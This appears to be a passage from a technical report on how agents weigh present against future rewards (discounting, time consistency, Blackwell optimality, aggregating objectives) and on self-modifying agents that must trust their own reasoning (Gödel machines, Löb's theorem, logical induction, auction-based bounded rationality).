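In the independent-challenge model, X averages 0.35 per patient and Y averages 0.3, so the model ranks X higher. But X can treat only every second patient, which cuts its average to 0.175. When Y has the ventilator free, the next patient is equally likely to be mild or severe. Y waits if the patient is mild and treats the patient if severe, which leaves the following patient without the ventilator. Y therefore gains an average of 0.3 for every 1.5 patients, or 0.2 per patient. Over 1,000 patients, the model predicts totals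 of 350 for X and 300 for Y, but the true totals are about 175 and 200.

The usual solution is to use a Markov decision process. The designer lists the states the world can be in, here "ventilator free" and "ventilator in use", and specifies how each action in each state affects the reward and the next state. The value of a history is then a sum of rewards over time, and the calculation includes the effect of one response on later challenges.

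A sum can still misrepresent preferences if the value of one outcome depends on another. Losing sight in one eye is bad, but then losing it in the other is far worse. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that theories which represent each period by a single number rule out some preferences of this kind. A designer can often handle such preferences by adding the earlier outcome to the state, so that the reward for losing sight in one eye depends on whether the agent is already blind in the other. The designer must still decide how to weigh rewards that come at different times.

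### Strotz, Koopmans and changing one's mind

In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a weighted sum in which earlier rewards usually count for more. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, write the value that an agent at time k gives to the rewards still to come as

$$\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d_{t-k}\,r_t,$$

where the weight d depends only on how far off the reward is.

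Suppose a person weights a payment t days away by 1/(1+t). If he can have 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow, he values them at 100 and 55, so he takes the 100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, he values them at 3.23 and 3.44, so he prefers the 110. He keeps that preference until the first payment is nine days away, when he values the two equally, and after that he prefers the 100. Lattimore and Hutter report that many people choose this way.

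A dealer could make money from him. Suppose he holds the claim to 100 dollars due in 30 days. He would pay 20 cents to exchange it for the claim to 110 dollars due in 31 days. On day 30, he would pay 40 dollars to change back, because he prefers 60 dollars now to 110 tomorrow. He ends up with less than 60 dollars, although each exchange seemed worthwhile when he made it.

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that weights that depend only on the delay prevent such reversals only if they shrink by a constant factor γ at every step. With a factor of γ per day, the person compares 100 with 110γ however far away the payments are. He always prefers the 110 if γ is above 0.909 and never does if it is below.

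In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans gave what Pitis calls the first axiomatic development of discounted sums. One axiom, stationarity, is roughly that if two futures begin the same way, removing the shared beginning and moving the rest earlier doesn't change which is better. Another requires some impatience, so that what happens in any finite time can matter against an infinite future. Anyone who accepts the axioms has to discount, but the axioms don't set the rate. An agent that halves the weight of a reward with each day of delay never reverses its preferences as time passes, yet it gives a reward a week away less than one per cent of the weight of the same reward today. Time consistency rules out one kind of conflict between an agent's earlier and later choices, but it doesn't show that the choices are wise.

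Axioms of this kind are also of limited use for building agents. Most cover streams of income or consumption whose outcomes are certain, while an agent on a hospital ward chooses among actions whose results it can't foresee.

### Four ways to compare two policies

Suppose policy A yields 1 at every step, and policy B yields 12 at every tenth step and nothing in between. The table compares them. Where it applies discounting, the first step has full weight.

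| Standard | A | B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 19 steps | 19 | 12 | A |
| Total over 20 steps | 20 | 24 | B |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 10 | 7.1 | A |
| Discount factor 0.96 | 25 | 24.8 | A |
| Discount factor 0.97 | 33.3 | 34.7 | B |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 100 | 114.6 | B |
| Average reward per step | 1 | 1.2 | B |

With a finite horizon, the answer depends on exactly when the agent's life ends. The lead changes back and forth until step 50, after which B is always ahead. A finite horizon is reasonable if the agent will be switched off at a known time, but Hutter (2006) observes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it does.

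A discount factor γ removes the need for an end date, but the designer still has to choose its value. One way to justify a value is to assume that the agent stops operating at each step with probability 1 − γ, and that rewards after that don't matter. A factor of 0.99 then corresponds to an expected life of 100 steps. The designer can therefore set the factor by measuring the risk of stopping, although this assumes that the risk never changes.

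Average reward requires no such choice, but the rewards in any finite part of the agent's life do not affect it. A policy that does nothing for a million steps and then follows B also averages 1.2.

Blackwell optimality, named after the statistician David Blackwell, is meant to keep the long view without this indifference. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. B ranks above A under this criterion because it is better at every factor above about 0.962. B also ranks above the policy that idles for a million steps first, because for factors close enough to 1, idling loses about 1.2 million units of reward and no later gain makes up for it. Blackwell proved in 1962 that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions.

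Blackwell optimality is the most attractive of the four standards for an agent that should care about the distant future without neglecting the present. However, it gives a real agent almost unlimited patience. It selects a policy that produces nothing for a thousand years if that policy then produces slightly more than its rival for ever.

### The wine that keeps improving

If a bottle of wine improves every year, so that opening it in year t is worth t/(t + 1), its value is 1/2 in the first year and 2/3 in the second. An agent that doesn't discount the future always does better by waiting another year. But if it always waits, it never drinks the wine and gets nothing, which is worse than opening the bottle at once. Hutter describes an agent in this position and sums up the problem by saying that immortal agents are lazy.

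With discounting, the best year to drink the wine is year 3 for a factor of 0.9 and year 31 for a factor of 0.999. The best year gets later without limit as the factor approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply because the wine has a different state for each of infinitely many ages. Average reward doesn't help either, because the average over an infinite life is zero whether or not the agent drinks the one bottle.

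An agent with a short moving horizon never drinks the wine either. If it cares only about this year and the next, then every year it plans to open the bottle the following year. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar example to show how badly a time-inconsistent agent can do. They point out that many game-playing programs have such a horizon, because they search to a fixed depth from each new position. Serious trouble seems rare in practice, presumably because few games reward players in this way.

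### Consistent weights that change with age

Strotz's result seems to leave the designer only one number to choose. But it assumes that the weights depend on delay alone, so that a woman of eighty discounts the next ten years just as she did at twenty. Lattimore and Hutter dropped this assumption. If $d_t^k$ is the weight that an agent gives at time k to a reward at time t, they prove that it keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

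$$d_t^k=\alpha_k\,d_t^1\quad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

The agent must always weigh the remaining rewards in the same proportions. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision, so α_k can be any positive number. Fixed proportions are necessary because, if the ratio between the weights of two dates changed as the agent grew older, one could choose a reward for each date so that the agent first preferred one and later the other.

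An agent with a fixed retirement date passes this test. If it gives equal weight to every year up to year 10 and none to later years, it opens the wine in year 10 and never wants to revise the plan. An agent with a two-year horizon that moves forward each year fails, because it gives the year after next no weight now but some weight a year later.

Small departures from consistency do limited harm. An agent's regret is the value it loses, by its original weights, because it later changes its plan. Lattimore and Hutter show that regret can't exceed the sum of the differences between the weights the agent uses at different times. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that ignores everything more than about 50 steps ahead has a regret bound of roughly 0.09 out of a possible 9. If it ignores everything more than about 10 steps ahead, the bound is about 4 out of a possible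 5.9, which guarantees very little. A machine can therefore limit how far ahead it plans without much inconsistency, provided the limit is distant enough.

An agent that knows it is inconsistent can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game. In the wine example with a two-year horizon, this year's self will wait only if it expects next year's self to drink. There are exactly two stable arrangements, one where the odd-year selves would open the bottle and one where the even-year selves would. The first self does better under the even-year arrangement, so it waits, and the agent drinks in year 2 for a value of 2/3. This approach requires the agent to know exactly how its preferences will change, and in other cases the selves may have no obvious way to agree on an arrangement. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to give an agent consistent weights from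 the start.

Shane Legg and Hutter suggested dropping explicit weights and considering only environments whose rewards shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The environment can then represent both impatience and the risks of delay. Russell and Subramanian similarly included the penalty for delay in the utility of a history. Someone still has to decide how fast the rewards should shrink.

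### When discounting and averaging agree

Hutter defines an agent's effective horizon as the time it takes to use up half of the remaining weight on future rewards. With a constant discount factor of 0.95, this horizon is about 13.5 steps, however old the agent is. For every such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. He notes that looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. With any constant factor below 1, an agent choosing between slot machines may settle permanently on an inferior one, because it values later rewards too little to justify further experiments.

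As an alternative, Hutter recommends weights that fall more slowly, such as 1/(t(t + 1)) for step t. The agent's effective horizon then equals its age, so it looks about 10 steps ahead at step 10 and about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. Hutter thinks this suits people too, since they seldom plan further ahead than the number of years they have already lived. The agent's plans are consistent because each step keeps the same weight as the agent ages.

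Over ten steps starting at step k, A's ten payments are worth 10/(k(k + 10)) and B's single payment of 12 is worth 12/((k + 9)(k + 10)). A is therefore the better choice until step 45, after which B is better. An agent with these weights can plan from the beginning to take small frequent payments at first and switch to large rare ones later.

Hutter then asked how the value of such an agent's future compares with its average reward. He defined

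$$U_m=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}r_i,\qquad V_k=\frac{\sum_{i\ge k}\gamma_i r_i}{\sum_{i\ge k}\gamma_i},$$

where γ_i is the weight of step i. U_m is the average reward over the first m steps. V_k is a weighted average of the rewards from step k on. His theorem is that if the weights never increase and have a finite sum, and if both U_m and V_k settle down to a limit as m and k grow, then the two limits are equal. This holds for any bounded sequence of rewards.

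The condition that both limits exist is important because one can exist without the other. With B and a constant factor of 0.99, V_k never settles. It rises from about 1.15 just after a payment to 1.26 just before the next one, while the average reward settles at 1.2. With the slower weights above, V_k also settles at 1.2, because the agent looks ahead over more payments as it ages. These weights are a boundary case, in which each limit exists if and only if the other does. If the effective horizon grows faster than the agent's age, V_k can settle even though the average reward does not.

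For an agent with a very long life, the theorem removes some of the conflict between the two standards, but it does not help a designer decide how much harm to accept early on. V_k counts only what happens from step k onward, so both limits leave out whatever happened in the first year, including the patients who did badly while a program was improving its models of disease.

### Discount factors that depend on the situation

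Pitis questioned whether the same discount factor should apply in every situation. He imagined an agent walking forever along a cliff that has a high, a middle and a low path. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. He assigned a value of 50 to staying on the high path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 100 to staying on the low path. He also assigned values to several routes that include jumps, and showed that no constant discount factor fits all the values if the model has only one state for each path.

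With a constant discount factor, the values of jumping now and jumping one step later determine the value of never jumping. Suppose that jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 if the agent does it at once and 70 if it waits a step. With a factor of 0.9, the reward for waiting that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying on the middle path for ever is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, although the designer wanted 0. A reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 on the middle path would fit all three values. In Pitis's example, a factor of 0.9 implies −20 for staying on the middle path and −30 for staying on the high one, which reverses the intended order.

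He derives a more general formula from seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between plans that differ only in what it would do in situations it will never reach. The sixth requires time consistency. The last says that if an agent follows one plan for n steps and then another, the value approaches that of following the first plan for ever as n grows. For an agent in state s that takes action a and then follows plan Π, it follows that

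$$U(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big],$$

where s′ is the next state, R is a reward and Γ is a discount factor that depends on the state and the action.

The factor Γ can exceed 1 in some situations, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier theorists had ruled this out by assuming that every imaginable sequence of events has bounded utility. If an action with a factor above 1 could repeat without end, values would grow without limit. Pitis replies that many imaginable sequences can't happen, just as a chess player never has to evaluate a game in which White opens with the same pawn move three times in a row.

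Pitis also proves that for any constant factor below 1, there is a set of rewards that gives the best policy exactly its true value, so an agent that finds the best policy will do the right thing. But the same rewards may rank the other policies wrongly, as they do with the high and middle paths. This is a serious problem for bounded optimality, which compares programs that usually fall short of the best policy. A designer who scores programs with a constant factor may choose the worse of two imperfect ones.

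The more flexible formula is harder to use because the designer must specify a discount factor for every state and action, and small errors can have large effects. Raising a constant factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady income by over 10 per cent. Researchers continue to work on discount factors that vary by state, as in *AdaGamma* (2026), but having a method for adjusting the factor is not enough to determine which preferences the agent ought to have.

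### Combining objectives with different time preferences

A machine often serves several people or aims at once, and they may not discount the future alike. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but he discounts play by a factor of 0.5 a day. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two values for each plan gives these totals:

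| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

He decides to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow he faces the same table and decides the same thing, so he plays every day and ends up with the worst plan of the four. Each objective has a constant discount factor and is consistent on its own, but their sum is inconsistent. The procrastination paradox is a different problem, which concerns agents that rely on proofs about their own future actions.

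Pitis proves that this is a general difficulty. He requires each objective and their combination to satisfy the axioms of expected utility and time consistency. He also requires that the agent be indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂. After one step, the first objective discounts the future by γ₁, the second by γ₂, and the combination by some single factor γ. For the weights to remain the same, it must be true that

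$$w_1\gamma_1=w_1\gamma\quad\text{and}\quad w_2\gamma_2=w_2\gamma,$$

so γ₁ and γ₂ have to be equal. If the objectives have different factors, no combination meets all the requirements.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. At each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. After a day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent goes to work as planned. It has to remember only one extra number for each objective, which makes this solution practical for a machine with little memory.

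But it gives the most patient objective almost complete control. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen from 1 to about 0.003. If the objectives belong to two people, the less patient one by then has hardly any influence, however reasonable his wishes are. The agent is consistent because it follows its first-day preferences on all later days.

Pitis thinks this is a strong case against relying on time consistency over long periods, since people's preferences change and they should not be bound by their ancestors' preferences. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights drift back towards the agent's current preferences. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much influence the past retains. He tested this on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to prefer an occasional day off. With η at 0, the agent plays for five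 days and then takes every tenth day off, which is worth 2.635 by the first day's preferences. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then takes every tenth day off, which is worth 3.105. With η at 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.2.

In this example, the first day's self gives up about 3 per cent of what it wants, and the later selves get their days off. That seems a good trade-off, but it depends on the first self caring little about the distant future. A first self that cared almost as much about the next century as about today would lose more. The designer also has to choose η, and Pitis leaves open how to set the combined discount factor, which he calls a normative question.

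### Long preferences with short plans

A machine with the right preferences may still be unable to plan far enough ahead to satisfy them. To cover 99 per cent of the total weight its preferences give to present and future steps, it must look about 44 steps ahead if the discount factor is 0.9 and about 460 if it is 0.99. A program may therefore plan with a smaller discount factor than the one its designer uses to judge it. This differs from the proposal by some researchers to give agents short-horizon preferences for safety, because the designer still cares about the distant future and only the planning is short.

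Pitis mentions several works that use discounting as such a tool. Apart from speed, one reason to use it is that planning far ahead can amplify errors in the agent's model of the world. Suppose the designer's discount factor is 0.99 and an agent chooses between option X, which gives a reward of 5 now, and option Y, which gives nothing now. Both give 1 at every later step, so X is better by 5. The agent doesn't know that the later rewards are equal and has to estimate the difference from data, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.1 per step.

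If it plans with 0.99, it multiplies this error by 99. It wrongly picks Y whenever it overestimates Y's advantage by more than about 0.05, which happens about 31 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 1.5. If it plans with 0.9, it multiplies the error by only 9 and almost never makes the mistake.

The shorter plan fails when Y really is better later on. If Y yields 1.1 at each later step, it is worth 4.9 more than X by the designer's standard, but an agent planning with 0.9 nearly always takes X. An agent planning with 0.99 is still wrong about 31 per cent of the time and again loses about 1.5 on average. Planning with 0.9 is therefore better if fewer than about 31 per cent of cases are of this second kind. Looking further ahead becomes more worthwhile as the model improves. With four times as much data, the typical error halves and this threshold drops to about 16 per cent.

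In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues showed more generally that a shorter planning horizon reduces the variety of policies an agent might end up with, which makes it less likely to fit its plan to chance patterns in the data. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the discount factor used for planning belongs to the program, and the designer's discount factor belongs to U. A bounded-optimal program for a patient designer may therefore plan as if it were impatient. This is a reason to shorten the planning horizon but not to change U, because the designer's discount factor is needed to judge whether the shorter plan did better.

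### What no algorithm can decide

Suppose an agent acts over an unlimited future and can observe only part of the state of the world, as a doctor sees symptoms but not the disease. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can always determine whether such an agent has a plan whose expected value exceeds a given figure. This holds whether rewards are discounted or averaged. With discounting, a planner can still get as close to the best value as it likes by ignoring everything after a late enough step, because it can calculate how little weight the later rewards carry. This doesn't work for average reward, because the rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect the long-run average.

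The proof covers plans that may need unlimited memory, but bounded optimality considers only programs that fit on a given machine. If the world also has finitely many states, the program and the world together have only finitely many combined states, so a designer can calculate the program's discounted value or average reward by solving a set of linear equations. In principle, the designer could do this for every program and pick the best, but there are far too many to try in practice.

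Limiting the agent to a finite machine also gives a definite answer to when it should open the wine. A machine with no calendar and only 20 bits of memory can count about a million years, so if future utility is not discounted, the best program waits about that long before opening the wine. With one more bit, it would wait twice as long. The date therefore depends on the size of the machine's memory, which has nothing to do with how much anyone would enjoy the wine.

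## Agents that must trust their own reasoning, 2003 to 2026

A designer looking for a bounded-optimal program works outside the machine and can spend months comparing candidates. A machine that can rewrite its own program has to compare programs itself, on the processor it needs for everything else, and each rewrite may change the reasoning it uses to judge the next one. Lipman's infinite hierarchy doesn't help such a machine, because it is constructed by a modeller outside the agent. Several researchers have since looked for designs in which a single level of reasoning can replace the whole hierarchy.

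### Rewriting only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a machine whose program has two parts. One deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each instruction uses, what the designer knows about the environment, the machine's starting program and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

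The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

$$u(\text{switch at time } t)>u(\text{keep the present program at time } t).$$

When it finds both, the machine switches. The replacement may change anything in the old program, including the proof searcher.

Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes any better replacement the search would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of utility per step. Replacement A, which does no further searching, would raise this to 1.5 at once, for a total of 1,500. If 100 more steps of searching would turn up replacement B, which earns 2 per step, waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 2 = 1,900, and the inequality is false for A. If B would take 700 steps to find, waiting is worth only 1,300, and the inequality is true. Schmidhuber concludes that every change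 the machine makes is globally optimal. He adds that the proof for a change also covers all the later changes it leads to, so all the meta-levels collapse into one.

The theorem applies only to the changes the machine makes, and doesn't show that searching for proofs was a good use of its time. To accept A, the machine has to prove something about what its own search would find over the next several hundred steps. As Schmidhuber notes, running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output, in which case the proof may come too late to be useful. Other cases are easier because the machine needs to prove only which side is larger. For example, it may have a short proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time the change takes.

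The first search may also be very slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher shares its time among all possible proof-writing programs and can halve a program's share for each extra bit of length. It is slower than any given proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, but for a 40-bit program that factor is about a trillion. The machine can improve the searcher only after the original one has found a proof. Schmidhuber states that the optimality is relative to whichever searcher the designer starts with, so that initial choice remains unexamined. The machine must also ignore every useful change that it can't prove useful.

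The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. Strictly, it requires them to be sound, meaning they prove only true statements, because consistent axioms can still prove a false one.

### Löb's theorem and the successor

*Tiling agents*, an entry on the rationality and AI website LessWrong, describes an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. When all the agents use the same axioms, the first can trust the others if it can prove that their conclusions will be true. However, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents it from proving this.

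Let T be a set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

So unless T can already prove φ, it cannot prove that a proof of φ would be reliable. If φ is "0 = 1", for example, proving □φ → φ amounts to proving that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent T can do that.

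Suppose an agent acts only when T proves that the action is safe, and is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't list the successor's actions in advance, since it wants the successor to find better ones. It knows only that T will prove "b is safe" for any action b that the successor takes. To conclude that b is safe, it needs the step from □φ to φ, but T proves that step only when T already proves that b is safe, so the agent would have to prove each of the successor's actions safe before building it.

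An agent can trust its successor's reasoning if the successor uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later theory add the assumption that the one before it is sound. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, which can trust one that uses T₃, and so on. The fifth successor uses only T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when whether a rewrite is better depends on the new program's later proofs. Any proof it finds would cover the later changes, as Schmidhuber says, but Löb's theorem is a reason to expect few such proofs. A rewrite that does exactly what the old program did, but faster, may avoid the obstacle.

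### The button that nobody presses

In *The Procrastination Paradox*, a technical note from a workshop in December 2013, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. It concerns a hoped-for endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is sound. If all the theories extend ordinary arithmetic, none of them is true of the ordinary whole numbers. They have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one.

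An agent that trusts its successors' proofs can put off its goal forever. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or leave the matter to an equally strong successor with the same goal. It reasons that the successor will either press the button or first prove that someone will press it later. The agent concludes that someone will press the button even if it doesn't do so today, so it leaves the matter to the successor. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button, although each has proved that someone will.

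Let W be the value of a day on which nobody has yet pressed the button. Pressing it is worth 1, and leaving it is worth γW, where γ is the discount factor, so

$$W=\max(1,\ \gamma W).$$

If γ is 1, then W = 1 satisfies the equation, and leaving the button is worth the same as pressing it. Each day's value of 1 depends on the next day's, so the equation can hold even if the agent never presses the button. If γ is 0.99, W = 1 is the only solution, and leaving the button is worth only 0.99, so the agent presses it today.

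The agent with the improving wine also waits for ever, but it gains something from each year's delay. The agent with the button gains nothing by waiting, and it goes wrong only because two conditions hold together. Its undiscounted utility does not penalize delay over an endless life, and its trust in its successor's reasoning rests on more reasoning of the same kind. The example therefore combines the problem of weighing near against distant outcomes with the problem of the regress, and solving either would get the button pressed.

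On the preference side, a discount factor, a final day or a 1 per cent daily risk that the successor breaks down is enough to get the button pressed. The weakening theories are enough on the reasoning side, because the agent that has only T₀ can't trust another agent to press it and must do so itself. But discounting makes the agent less patient about everything else it cares about, and the weakening theories limit how many times it can replace itself.

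### Probabilities as market prices

Löb's theorem restricts what an agent can prove about its own proofs, but the agent could still be 99 per cent confident in them. Standard probability theory doesn't help much here, because it immediately gives every logical truth a probability of 1. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that a bounded reasoner's estimates can't be expected to satisfy the laws of probability, since satisfying them takes computation.

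Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, proposed a standard for estimates that improve over time. They treat each mathematical statement as a share worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The reasoner trades with programs that run in polynomial time, while a theorem prover settles more and more statements. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such program with a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from it. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a computer can run such a reasoner, whatever process of deduction settles the statements.

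Suppose that each day the reasoner sets a price of 5 cents on the statement that a certain remote digit of π is a 7, using a different digit every day. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who buys one share a day gains an average of 5 cents per share once the prover settles the statements. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake.

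Some statements are never settled. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), the framework handles them by considering every way of marking statements true or false that obeys the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not". An unprovable statement can therefore keep a price above zero, and the prices of a statement and its negation add up to $1.

The claim that a program will give the right answer by a certain step is also a mathematical statement, as is a claim about the reasoner's own later prices. A logical inductor prices all these statements in one market, so there is no second market above it to check the first. Garrabrant and colleagues report that logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning. Löb's theorem rules out roughly this kind of trust for an agent that relies only on proof.

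The standard rules out only unlimited profits, so a reasoner can set absurd prices for the first billion days and still meet it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* also notes that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computing a task will need. A machine like Protos needs such an estimate to decide whether another second of computing is worthwhile.

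### An auction among hypotheses

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't act. Making it choose the action with the highest expected utility causes problems, because it would need to evaluate what would happen if it took an action that it doesn't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice that avoids such counterfactual claims.

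Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. After each one it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which the theory defines only for the option the agent takes. At each decision, every hypothesis in some class recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have followed that hypothesis's recommendations often enough to show that the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that keeps growing.

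Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account, and in round n the agent adds a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²), to the account of hypothesis i. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its balance if that is lower. The agent takes the action that the highest bidder recommends, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose one option always yields 0.6, while another yields 1 or 0 depending on a remote binary digit of π, for an average of about 0.5. An accurate hypothesis recommends the first option and promises 0.6. It can keep bidding 0.6 forever because it earns back each bid. An overpromising hypothesis recommends the second option and promises 0.9. Once the accurate hypothesis has 0.6 to bid, the overpromising one must bid at least that much to win, so it loses at least 0.1 on average each time it wins. Its only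 other income is the allowance, which for the first hypothesis on the list totals about 7.5 by round 1,000 and 14.4 by round 1,000,000. On average, then, it can win only about 75 of the first thousand rounds and 144 of the first million. The allowances never stop, so the agent never completely stops testing the hypothesis.

The auction also prevents the agent from overestimating its rewards by more than the total of all the allowances. With the formula above, this total comes to at most 0.48 per round over the first 10 rounds and 0.012 per round over the first 1,000.

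Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can always quickly identify an option with a reward of at least L, its long-run average reward is at least L. It also eventually averages at least the mean reward of any option whose rewards it cannot predict. It learns to prefer a sure 0.6 to a bet on a remote digit of π, whereas the theory that troubled Savage would require it to calculate the digit.

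The learning agent can also cope with a prediction of its own choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew everything that follows from its own program would know its choice beforehand and then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. The learning agent learns that it gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it settles on the first.

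Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, though only a little more. Without the extra time, a hypothesis could compute the agent's next action, recommend a different one and predict a reward of 1 for it, and the agent would never test that prediction. The agent therefore can't include its own procedure among the hypotheses it evaluates. It avoids a regress because no second auction judges the first, but this also means that nothing inside the agent has checked the auction.

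Both conditions concern only the long run. An agent could choose at random for a million rounds and still satisfy them, just as a policy that idles for a million steps can have the highest average reward. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which they accept in exchange for a design that one can actually build, whereas a bounded-optimal program is generally hard to find. The conditions also leave much undecided. For example, two agents that satisfy them may end up almost always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma or almost always defecting.

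The guarantee does not cover effects on later decisions. The agent learns to choose whatever gives the highest reward in the current round, even if its choice determines which problem it faces next. In this report's terms, it has a short-horizon preference. On the ward with one ventilator, a hypothesis that recommends ventilating a patient whenever possible can promise 0.1 for each mild case, and following it always yields that reward. The agent must match this in the long run, so it ends up behaving like program X. An agent that behaved like program Y, which does better by saving the ventilator for severe cases, would violate the theory's conditions.

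Oesterheld and colleagues mention in a footnote that an auction for combinations of decisions could optimise across them, but they don't develop the idea. A designer could also treat a whole month on the ward as one decision. The reward would then include most of each patient's effect on the next, but the agent would need 83 years to complete a thousand rounds.

### A price on leaving the default

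Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, reject metareasoning as a definition of bounded rationality. Their argument is close to Conlisk's. If a metareasoner subtracts the cost C(π) of evaluating a policy π from its utility U(π), it gets a new function to maximise, usually a harder one, and maximising that function also uses resources. They conclude that no agent can fully account for its own resources for deliberation, though it may still use metareasoning as a tool.

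In their alternative, the agent tries to maximise U and runs out of resources at a moment it can't foresee. It never calculates how much of its resources its thinking uses, but to an observer its choices look like a deliberate trade-off between utility and effort.

Ortega and colleagues model that effort as a random search. If an eighth of the options are acceptable, an agent that draws options at random needs eight draws on average. They make the cost proportional to the logarithm of this number, here 3 bits, so that when an agent narrows its search in two stages, the two costs add up. For an agent that starts with default probabilities Q(x) and ends with probabilities P(x), they arrive at the objective

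$$F[P]=\sum_x P(x)U(x)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and 1/α is the price of each unit of that distance. The best probabilities are

$$P(x)=\frac{Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}}{\sum_y Q(y)\,e^{\alpha U(y)}}.$$

In the respiratory case, ventilating was worth 0.78 and not ventilating 0.72. Suppose the machine's default is to ventilate 20 per cent of such patients, which gives an expected utility of 0.732. The formula then produces these results:

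| α | Price (1/α) | Chance of ventilating | Expected utility | Cost of leaving the default | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 31% | 0.739 | 0.004 | 0.735 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 83% | 0.770 | 0.019 | 0.751 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.779 | 0.015 | 0.764 |

The machine can follow the rule without calculating these figures. It draws an option from the default, evaluates it and accepts it with probability e^(α(U − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws another. With α at 100 this takes about five draws, so it makes no sense when there are only two options, which the machine could compare directly with two evaluations.

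The method is much better suited to large sets of policies. Ortega and colleagues tried it on a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. By their formulas, an agent with α = 10 inspects about 19 policies on average and gets a utility of 0.89, while a policy picked at random has an average utility of 0.33. With α = 100, the agent inspects about 199 policies and gets 0.99. These figures would be nearly the same for a billion policies.

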